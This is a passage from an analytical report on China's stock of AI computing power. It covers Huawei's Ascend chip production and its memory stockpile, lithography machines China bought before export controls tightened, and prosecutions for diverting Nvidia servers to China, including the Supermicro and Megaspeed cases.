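| Huawei's share of the stock | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Used for 910Bs | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Used for 910Cs | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Working 910Cs that this allows | 280,000 | About 60,000 |

Most of the disagreement is about 910Bs. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024. If the memory for all of them came from the 13 million stacks, Huawei had almost none left by the end of 2025, as they predicted. Epoch AI subtracts from the stock only the memory used in chips from late 2024. That makes sense if Huawei bought nearly all of the memory at the end of 2024, but Reuters' sources said the stockpiling had begun much earlier.

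Epoch AI's estimate of the leftover memory also depends heavily on Huawei's share of the memory, for which Epoch AI offers no direct evidence. If that share was 70% instead of 80%, Huawei could have made only 150,000 more 910Cs, and if it was about 58%, Huawei would have had no memory left.

The dies probably lasted a little longer. Patel and colleagues' figures imply that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 used about 2.5 million dies, assuming Epoch AI's rate of packaging losses. SMIC made some of these, so at least 400,000 of the 2.9 million dies from TSMC should have remained at the start of 2026. Patel and colleagues expected those to run out by mid-2026. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that buyers could no longer get the 910C. Either a shortage of parts or strong demand could explain this.

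### Huawei's output in 2026

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall from 805,000 chips in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026, unless smugglers brought in more memory. They thought CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce only about two million stacks of HBM. They believed Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs with unlimited memory.

Epoch AI estimates that production will instead nearly double, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million. It adds up the chips that each source of memory could support:

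| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM left from 2024 | 280,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei saved by using smuggled memory in 2025 | 150,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the total comes from a redesign that divides the work of serving a model between two chips, so that one of them can use slower memory that is easier to make than HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale serving. A model first processes the user's whole request, a stage called prefill, which requires a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data the chip fetches from memory. It then generates the answer, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill,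 with as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. The 950DT has two and a half times the 950PR's bandwidth and handles the second stage, so Huawei can save its HBM for generating answers.

The redesign also suits SMIC because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. Each 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, compared with about 665 for each die in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made this change because it could no longer rely on dies from TSMC.

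The forecast looks much more accurate for chips that use HBM. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei will make 750,000 of those in 2026, slightly fewer than in 2025. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues predicted, and each needs less memory than a 910C. They were right that Chinese HBM could not replace the foreign supply within a year. Their total was too low because they ruled out slower memory, left out smuggling and expected the old stock to be gone.

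Computing power has grown more slowly than the number of chips, because a 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100e, or about 0.6 per chip.

Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is a projection, so it cannot yet disprove other estimates. It matches a Wall Street Journal report of how many Ascend chips Huawei expected to ship, but this is weak support because Epoch AI took its number of 950PRs from a report of Huawei's own plans. If Huawei falls behind those plans, both figures will be too high.

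Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips with Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. It assumes that CXMT reaches its expected 2026 HBM capacity only at the end of the year, and that a finished chip takes five months from the start of work on the memory wafer. Together these assumptions reduce the estimate by a factor of four, to 240,000. Even that may be too high, because *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying who made it. Without the 240,000, Epoch AI's total would be about 1.26 million.

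The figures for smuggled memory are the least reliable. Epoch AI treats unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors that allegedly supplied it as smuggling, and converts that revenue into memory at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Prices have also changed since 2025. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, a recent type, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year, according to Stan. If the distributors raised their prices too, the same revenue would represent far less memory, and the estimate of 80,000 chips for 2026 would be too high.

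### Memory after the stockpile

By November 2026 Huawei was asking some customers to find HBM themselves, The Information reported. Huawei had told them that its next flagship chip, the 960DT, would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which American rules bar both companies from selling to China. Both companies say they follow the rules. The article relies on unnamed dealers and customers and gives no quantities, so it can't show how much memory smugglers are bringing in. But Huawei would have little reason to ask customers for memory if it still had a large stock of a suitable kind. Its leftover HBM2E would not help much, because it is too slow for the 950DT and presumably for the 960DT.

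Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the foreign stock in 2026. After that, its supply of HBM will depend on smuggling and on how quickly Chinese factories can expand. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Huawei will have to share this memory with other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under a million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. That is only slightly more than Epoch AI expects for 2026 with the help of the old stock, smuggled memory and the 950PR.

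## Chipmaking machines bought ahead of export controls

Once Huawei runs out of foreign parts, it will depend mostly on Chinese factories. Those factories rely on foreign machines, many of which Chinese firms bought between one export rule and the next.

A stockpiled AI chip supplies its full computing power soon after its owner installs it, then wears out in a few years. A chipmaking machine only helps produce chips once its owner has built a plant, bought many other kinds of equipment to work beside it, and tuned the whole line until it produces usable dies. It can then keep working for much longer than a chip. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the possible life of one important type of machine at 30 years with regular maintenance.

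### Printing modern chips on older machines

That type is the immersion lithography machine. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on a wafer with light, and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for them. Its best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Netherlands has barred their export to China since 2019. Immersion machines are a generation older. They use light of a longer wavelength and sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

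The industry names its manufacturing processes in nanometres, and a lower number means a denser chip. An immersion machine cannot print the finest parts of a 7-nanometre chip in one exposure, but a plant can split the pattern across two to four exposures. This method, called multi-patterning, is slow and causes more defects, but SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper from AEI, another Washington think tank.

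### Buying between the rules

The American rules of October 2022 did not apply to most sales by ASML or Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker. The Dutch government did not restrict ASML's three most advanced immersion models until late 2023, and it tightened its rules again in September 2024. AEI describes the delay as a two-year window for stockpiling. Patel and colleagues describe such delays as a regular pattern, in which Japan and the Netherlands match a new American control about six months late or never, and Chinese firms use the time to order years' worth of equipment.

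ASML's sales show the rush. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report based on data from the five largest toolmakers, gives China's share of the machines ASML sold:

| Financial year | Immersion machines | Older "dry" machines | All lithography machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | 36% | 29% |
| 2023 | 45% | 52% | 44% |
| 2024 | 70% | 64% | 59% |

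China bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's 2025 testimony to Congress. Chinese orders for ASML's top models fell to zero after the Dutch restrictions, but orders for the older NXT:1980i, which can also make 7-nanometre chips, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. American rules required a licence for the NXT:1980i only at certain advanced plants, so other Chinese plants could buy it freely, supposedly to make simpler chips.

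China spent $38 billion at the five toolmakers in 2024, up 66% from about $23 billion in 2022. *China's Chipmaking Still Crippled by US Block of Dutch Lithography* cites a TechInsights estimate that puts the 2024 total at $41 billion, or 40% of world sales. Much of this money had little to do with AI, because China was also building plants for the simpler chips used in cars and appliances. McGuire notes that almost 60% of the world's new plants of that kind between 2023 and 2025 were Chinese. Total spending is therefore a poor measure of the AI reserve, and the number of immersion machines is a better one.

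Gaps between allied countries' rules also changed which companies sold the equipment. The three big American toolmakers cut their sales to Chinese firms already under US restrictions by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. Over the same period, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to such firms, with ASML alone selling them $2.98 billion of equipment in 2024. American toolmakers could still get licences for some sales. BIS approved 110 of the 196 licences that one toolmaker requested for sales to SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and refused 22. The committee did not look for illegal sales and does not accuse any toolmaker of making them.

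Buying has since slowed, but China had already built up a large stock. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports 343 immersion machines in China, including 270 from ASML that can make 7-nanometre chips. If ASML sold about as many immersion machines worldwide in 2023 as in 2024, China bought nearly 150 in those two years, or more than two-fifths of the 343.

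### SMIC, CXMT and Huawei's own plants

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The House committee, writing a month later, saw only "limited expansion" in China's advanced capacity since the controls began. Neither published plant-level figures that would resolve the disagreement. Advanced capacity is hard to measure partly because SMIC describes its new plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as 28-nanometre sites, while McGuire cites unspecified evidence that they are working on much denser chips.

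Patel and colleagues say the memory maker CXMT expected to be added to the Entity List in 2024 and stockpiled years' worth of tools, but the government never listed it. In September 2025, CXMT had a capacity of just over 250,000 wafers a month. Most of its lines make ordinary memory, and at that time it had not installed the extra equipment needed to convert them to HBM.

Huawei is the hardest of the three to follow because it works through a network of nominally independent companies. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) estimate in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that the network spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer two years after it had bought almost nothing. The House committee names SwaySure, PST and SiEn as members. All three were among the top 30 Chinese customers of every big toolmaker from 2022 to 2024, but the United States didn't put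 them on its Entity List until December 2024. According to McGuire, other Huawei-linked plants were still unlisted in November 2025, some across the street from listed ones. Patel and colleagues cite reports that the network could out-produce SMIC in 2026, but little public evidence shows what its plants make.

### From machines to chips

How many Ascend chips could these plants make? A wafer has room for about 80 of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies, and each chip needs two:

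910Cs a month = wafers a month × 80 × yield ÷ 2

CSIS's source put SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, at about 20%. The table compares this with a hypothetical 50% for a more mature process.

| Wafers a month | Yield | Working dies a month | 910Cs a month | 910Cs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20% | 320,000 | 160,000 | 1.9 million |
| 20,000 | 50% | 800,000 | 400,000 | 4.8 million |
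| 45,000 | 20% | 720,000 | 360,000 | 4.3 million |
| 45,000 | 50% | 1.8 million | 900,000 | 10.8 million |

Packaging would ruin roughly another fifth of the dies. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month are enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That cannot be right, because those wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies. The writers may have meant millions a year. At a 20% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would give 3.8 million dies a year, more than the roughly 2.5 million they expected from SMIC in 2025.

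Smaller dies make better use of each wafer. Epoch AI notes that yield falls exponentially as a die gets larger:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

A 20% yield on a 665-square-millimetre die implies about 0.24 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that density, 38% of the 400-square-millimetre dies in the newer Ascend 950 would work. About 143 of these dies fit on a wafer, so a wafer would yield 54 good dies, compared with 16 of the larger ones. A 950 is slower than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s would still provide about twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs. SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, so its defect rate may well differ.

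On these assumptions, all the Ascends Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need about 10,000 wafers a month. That is less than a quarter of the capacity Patel and colleagues attribute to SMIC at the end of 2025, although SMIC also makes phone processors and other firms' AI chips. For now, memory limits production more than wafer capacity does, so extra lithography machines would add few Ascends until China has more memory.

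The lithography machines also seem to be plentiful. AEI calculates that one machine running nonstop could make at most 2.4 million exposures a year. A 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and a plant has to repeat about a dozen of them, so each wafer needs roughly 100 exposures. At half the maximum rate, and with every exposure done on an immersion machine, one machine could handle about 1,000 wafers a month. The 90 machines bought in 2024 could then handle 90,000 wafers a month, twice SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. AEI gives a higher estimate of "several million" wafers a year for those 90 machines, which would require plants to run them close to the maximum rate or print the easier layers on simpler machines.

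Many of the immersion machines make memory or simpler chips, and some may still be in crates. A plant could later switch some of them to making AI chips, but only if it also had the other equipment that 7-nanometre production needs.

### Servicing, missing tools and yield

An industry expert cited by CNAS says immersion machines need specialist maintenance about every six months. CNAS expects China's fleet to degrade significantly within a year without it, and McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep the machines running at all. Both want a ban on servicing. Their predictions are untested because ASML has continued to maintain machines in China.

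The nearest precedent suggests Chinese plants might cope better than this. American toolmakers stopped all support at advanced Chinese plants after US rules forbade it, and SMIC kept making 7-nanometre chips. But SMIC still had help from Dutch and Japanese engineers, and lithography machines are the hardest for Chinese firms to replace. Under current rules ASML can do basic maintenance but not significant upgrades, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Chinese plants have obtained upgrades through other channels. If they have more machines than they need, they could also strip some for parts.

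A production line also needs machines that etch patterns, deposit thin films and inspect the result. McGuire says American and allied firms make all the advanced versions of these machines. He estimates that a plant with only Chinese equipment could probably make 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004.

China is trying to fill the gap in lithography. It began producing its own immersion machines in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* reports that five are planned, compared with about 130 a year from ASML, and that nobody has published the machine's speed or accuracy. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) considers the new machines not yet ready for production. A Chinese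 EUV prototype is unlikely to enter commercial use before 2030.

Yield is the limit that Chinese engineers can improve most with practice, though it may fall first as they move to denser chips that need more exposures. AEI cites an estimate that yields on SMIC's 5-nanometre process are as low as 20% and that the process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's. Low yields make chips expensive, but a state that badly wants them can pay for the wasted wafers.

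### Whether new rules would reach machines already in China

A ban on new sales would leave existing machines in place, so the rules on servicing matter more for this reserve. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reported that the Biden administration pressed the Dutch government in 2024 to stop companies from servicing machines sold before its controls. The Dutch did not impose a general ban on servicing, and Chiu wrote in October 2026 that servicing was continuing.

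The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April 2026, would ban selling or servicing immersion machines anywhere in China. It would also cut off all foreign equipment and technical support to every plant run by SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong or YMTC, according to the Office of Senator Kim, a sponsor. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before the United States applied its own rules to their companies. Chinese buyers could use that time to stock up on spare parts, much as they used earlier delays to buy machines.

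The MATCH Act had not become law by early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The MATCH Act is probably one of the three, since lawmakers were trying to add it in July. Its terms on servicing could still change before a final vote.

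The government might not need a new law, because an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids servicing goods involved in an export violation. McGuire proposes that BIS presume China's advanced plants probably either obtained equipment unlawfully or use it to make forbidden chips. The first presumption would be hard to defend for the many machines that ASML sold legally. The second is stronger for plants that make chips for Huawei, but BIS would have to show which plants do.

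### What outsiders can count

Chipmaking machines are easier to count than chips when they are sold. ASML makes nearly all the immersion lithography machines, each of which costs tens of millions of dollars, and it reports how many it ships. The House committee could therefore calculate China's share by asking the manufacturers.

Chipmaking machines are much harder to track after delivery. A company can buy a machine to make simple chips, then move it to another plant or use it to make denser chips. Sales records don't show whether the company has unpacked the machine, which chips it makes or how many of them work. Teardowns can identify the process used to make a chip, but they don't show a plant's total output.

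ASML's engineers probably know more about this fleet of machines than any other outsiders, because they work inside some of the plants, including SMIC's and Huawei's. A servicing ban would end that access, so the United States and its allies would probably know less about the fleet while trying to wear it down.

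## The Supermicro case: servers diverted through a third country

AI servers, like chipmaking machines, are easy to count at sale but hard to track afterwards. Supermicro, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In the largest chip-smuggling case so far, American prosecutors allege that three people connected to the company arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a firm in Southeast Asia, and that the firm passed many of them on to China.

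### What prosecutors allege

A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro who was then a board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

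The US Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang told executives of the Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, what to order. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repackaged the servers and sent them to China, where brokers had found the buyers. Nobody involved had a licence to export them there. Epoch AI thinks Company-1 is not Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that has faced separate allegations.

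Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a total that news reports often misreport as the value of the smuggled servers. Prosecutors give a value for the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say it was at least $510 million. For the other servers, they allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many and that "most" of those it ordered for the defendants ended up in China.

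According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Supermicro's compliance staff put some shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds lifted, and accuse the defendants of misleading both the company's auditors and US government inspectors about where the servers were.

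### Pleas and denials

Liaw denies the charges, and a judge released him on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*. Sun also pleaded not guilty at first. On 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported. Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

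Sun's plea is strong evidence that the diversion happened, but it doesn't establish how many servers went to China or what Liaw knew. No jury has yet heard the evidence on either point. Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), so more evidence may emerge at Liaw's trial.

The date of that trial is uncertain. The court moved it from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro, as Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. In December, EconoTimes gave Liaw's next court date as 3 May 2027, which may mean a further delay. EconoTimes also dated Sun's plea agreement to 12 November, five weeks after other outlets had reported the plea. Every report that dates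 Sun's sentencing puts it in September 2027.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the company was a victim. In August, Supermicro (2026) announced that an inquiry led by two of its independent directors had found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products directly to buyers it knew to be restricted. Both findings could be true even if prosecutors prove their whole case, because Liaw had left the company by then and the direct buyer was a Southeast Asian firm not known to be restricted. The company also dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules.

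An earlier inquiry shows how little such reviews can catch. In 2024 a board member examined 11 of Supermicro's export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade the controls. Gerut (2026) points out in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the alleged scheme was running at the time.

### The Taiwanese indictment

In Taiwan, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people on 24 August 2026 in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a more recent Blackwell chip. The defendants include an Nvidia manager and two former Supermicro employees. *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives the number of defendants as nine, but the headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) has eight.

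Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. Prosecutors accuse the Nvidia manager of authorising the release of the chips. He is also named Chang, but he is not the Chang charged in New York. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations. Supermicro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

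### From dollars to chips

Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. That works out at roughly $31,000 per chip. The indictment names the H100, H200 and B200 but gives no total for each, so Epoch AI assumes that half the chips were B200s:

(40,000 B200s × 2.5) + (40,000 H100s and H200s × 1) ≈ 140,000 H100e

The price looks low, given that Company-1 bought complete servers. An eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than the chips inside it. The case of Greg Lui, a Californian computer dealer, offers a rough comparison. He allegedly ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. If each held eight chips, the price was about $35,000 per chip in 2023 or 2024, before the more expensive B200 was widely available. A mix of chips that was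 half B200s should have cost more per chip.

The share that reached China matters even more. In its model of total smuggling, Epoch AI allows for between $1.25 billion and the full $2.5 billion having reached China. The table also includes the $510 million figure that prosecutors give, and a case in which each chip, with its share of the server, cost 38% more than Epoch AI's figures imply.

| Value of servers that reached China | H100e at Epoch AI's price | H100e at a price 38% higher |
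|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | 141,000 | 102,000 |
| $1.25 billion | 71,000 | 51,000 |
| $510 million | 29,000 | 21,000 |

These numbers could be higher or lower depending on the mix of chips. The total would be about 110,000 H100e if a quarter of the 80,000 chips were B200s and about 170,000 if three-quarters were, although in the second case the same money would have bought fewer chips.

Prices might also have been higher than this suggests. An FBI official said the defendants had diverted "hundreds of servers", though he may have been speaking loosely. If fewer than a thousand servers accounted for the $510 million, they cost more than half a million dollars each, and at that price $2.5 billion would have bought no more than about 39,000 chips.

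Even 21,000 H100e is about ten times the cluster on which DeepSeek says it trained V3.

### Other prosecutions

The other cases are much smaller, but the evidence for some of them is firmer. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in the case of a company called Hao Global, so it doesn't have to guess a price or a mix of chips. It believes the chips reached China because a plea deal indicates that they did.

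The FBI arrested Lui on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. His company, EarthMade Computer, allegedly received $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. At the price of his 27 servers, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official says Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Proof of that would be unusually direct evidence that some smuggled chips belong to the state rather than to private companies.

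Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, allege that a property company that did no actual property business was a front for sending 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, both of newer chips.

| Case | Chips allegedly sent to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 12,000 to 80,000 | 21,000 to 141,000 |
| Lui | About 8,500 | About 8,500, if all were H100s |
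| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | About 590, at eight per server | About 1,500, counting a B300 as a B200 |
| Tampa | 400 | 126 |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed schemes account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases up to the end of 2025. One undiscovered scheme as large as either would matter more than dozens of cases like the one in Tampa.

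*Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes two attempted purchases that failed early. In October 2023, three business partners allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, supposedly for customers in Thailand, but one company's compliance checks blocked the order. A second order for 500 servers also fell through. Sellers can evidently stop a large diversion when their staff examine the customer closely.

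### How the route works

Most of these schemes follow the usual pattern of diversion, in which goods are sold to a buyer in a permitted country and then shipped on to China. The export from the United States looks like thousands of legitimate ones. For example, American rules did not require a licence for exports to Malaysia or Singapore when Lui's shipments left.

The first sale is lawful only if the seller doesn't know the goods will be diverted. The allegations against Liaw matter beyond his own case because the government relies on manufacturers to check their customers, and prosecutors say Liaw, a senior executive of the manufacturer, was directing the customer's orders. The defendants also allegedly used false documents to show Company-1 as the final user, which would make the seller's records unreliable.

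In November 2026, BIS announced a licence requirement that covers Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes. Officials can now examine the buyer before the chips leave, but they still have to tell a real data-centre company from a front. The rule also does not list Japan, through which eight of the servers in the Keelung case allegedly passed.

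Intermediaries also supply Russia, though mostly with a different kind of chip. Gerut recounts that a Ukrainian government agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American, and that a 2024 US Senate report found such goods often travel through Chinese smuggling networks. Most are cheap parts, such as microcontrollers, that are also used in cars and household appliances. Russia can therefore get controlled electronics through third countries, but this is not evidence that it has a reserve of AI chips.

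### The market inside China

Once the servers are in China, dealers openly look for customers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. Many sold dozens of chips a month. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. One dealer told its reporter that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

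A broker who called himself William arranged a far larger deal, a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Epoch AI counts the order as 2,400 chips at $50,000 each. The order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still includes the chips in its tally of smuggled hardware.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. On $510 million worth of servers, that would leave $255 million to $510 million for brokers, shippers and everyone else along the route. Greg Thomas, whose company monitors unofficial trade in semiconductors, told Gerut that the money is "just too good".

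Demand rose in April 2025, when the United States stopped sales of the H20, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese firms could then buy legally. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips reached China in about three months. One dealer, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of that. The B200 was the most sought-after model and widely available, although the United States had never allowed its sale to China. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

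Many of those chips may be the same ones that appear in the Supermicro indictment. The $510 million shipment took place in the same months. At 1.5 to 2 times the original price, it would have sold for between $765 million and just over $1 billion, which could account for most or all of the Financial Times figure. The newspaper also repeatedly mentioned Supermicro as a maker of the servers on sale, along with Dell and Asus. Nobody outside the trade knows how large the overlap is, so Epoch AI treats thefts from the export side and sales inside China as two measures of the same flow and does not add them together.

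Reporters can only find dealers who are looking for customers. If a large AI company arranged its own imports, the chips would never appear on the market. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers or brokers, partly because every diversion case it knew of involved middlemen. But schemes with middlemen are the easiest to discover, so the true share could be lower.

### Why enforcement comes late

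According to the indictment, the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023. Commerce Department inspectors checked on Company-1's servers in December 2025, seven months after $510 million worth of them had allegedly gone to China. The charges followed in March 2026. Lui allegedly made his shipments in 2023 and 2024, but a grand jury did not indict him until September 2026.

The route causes much of the delay. Customs officers see a permitted export, and the illegal step happens later in another country, where American investigators have less access to records and witnesses. To win a criminal case, prosecutors must also show that the defendants knew where the servers were going. David Rybicki, a lawyer who works on such investigations, told Gerut that most take years. Once investigators catch a repeat offender, they can trace earlier shipments, which is why Epoch AI considers smuggling easier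 to detect afterwards than to intercept.

BIS is also small for the task. For the 2027 financial year, the Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions, which Gerut says would double the workforce devoted to export controls. Congress had already approved an extra $44 million to fight illegal technology exports, and there are plans for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The $450 million is less than the value of the servers that allegedly reached China in those few weeks of 2025, and it would also have to cover many goods besides AI chips.

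Large fines can make BIS seem to do more about smuggled servers than it does. In the year to May 2026, it announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for illegal transfers of chip technology to China. About $347 million of that came from two companies that don't sell AI servers: Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, and Cadence, which makes chip design software. Applied Materials' penalty was $252 million, twice the value of the equipment it had shipped.

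Because of these delays, counts for past years that rely on court cases will probably keep rising. Epoch AI published its list in April 2026, too early to include Lui's alleged shipments from two years before. New cases rarely reduce the reserve, however, because the chips that authorities have kept out are mostly those they stopped on the way, such as the 56 servers in Taiwan and 50 H200s in the Tampa case.

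## Megaspeed and the chips Chinese firms use abroad

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI servers, has imported tens of thousands more Nvidia chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres. Nobody has publicly shown where the rest are, and Megaspeed has not been charged, unlike the defendants in the Supermicro case. Megaspeed also rents chips to Chinese companies that use them remotely without importing them. Epoch AI lists Megaspeed among the largest diversion cases, but some of its chips may belong in a count of rented computing power rather than diverted chips.

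Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. In 2023, a few months after the first American chip controls, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, according to the Thai newspaper Thairath Online. The New York Times reported in *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed then quickly bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company. Much of the trade would therefore not have appeared on Nvidia's list of direct customers.

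### The missing 50,000 chips

Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, or about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. That averages about $34,000 per chip, close to the price in the Lui case, so the count is at least plausible. According to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, Bloomberg compared the imports with what Nvidia had seen at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia had seen about 86,000 chips, which leaves 50,000 unaccounted for.

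The missing chips amount to about 88,000 H100e if half were B200s and half were H100s or H200s. The total could range from 50,000 to 125,000 H100e, depending on the mix.

Diversion to China would explain the gap, but so would several more ordinary possibilities. A company that buys this fast may have servers in warehouses, waiting for a building or a power connection. Megaspeed may have resold some chips or put them in data centres that Nvidia did not visit. The customs total runs to November 2025, so any chips that arrived after Nvidia's checks would be missing from the site count. Megaspeed could also have moved servers between Malaysia and Indonesia, so the same chips might appear in both countries' import records.

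These explanations are easier to believe for a few thousand chips than for 50,000, which would have cost about $1.7 billion, because a company that rents out chips loses money on those it leaves in storage. But the public evidence includes no shipping record for the missing chips and doesn't identify a Chinese buyer, so it is weaker than the evidence in the Supermicro case.

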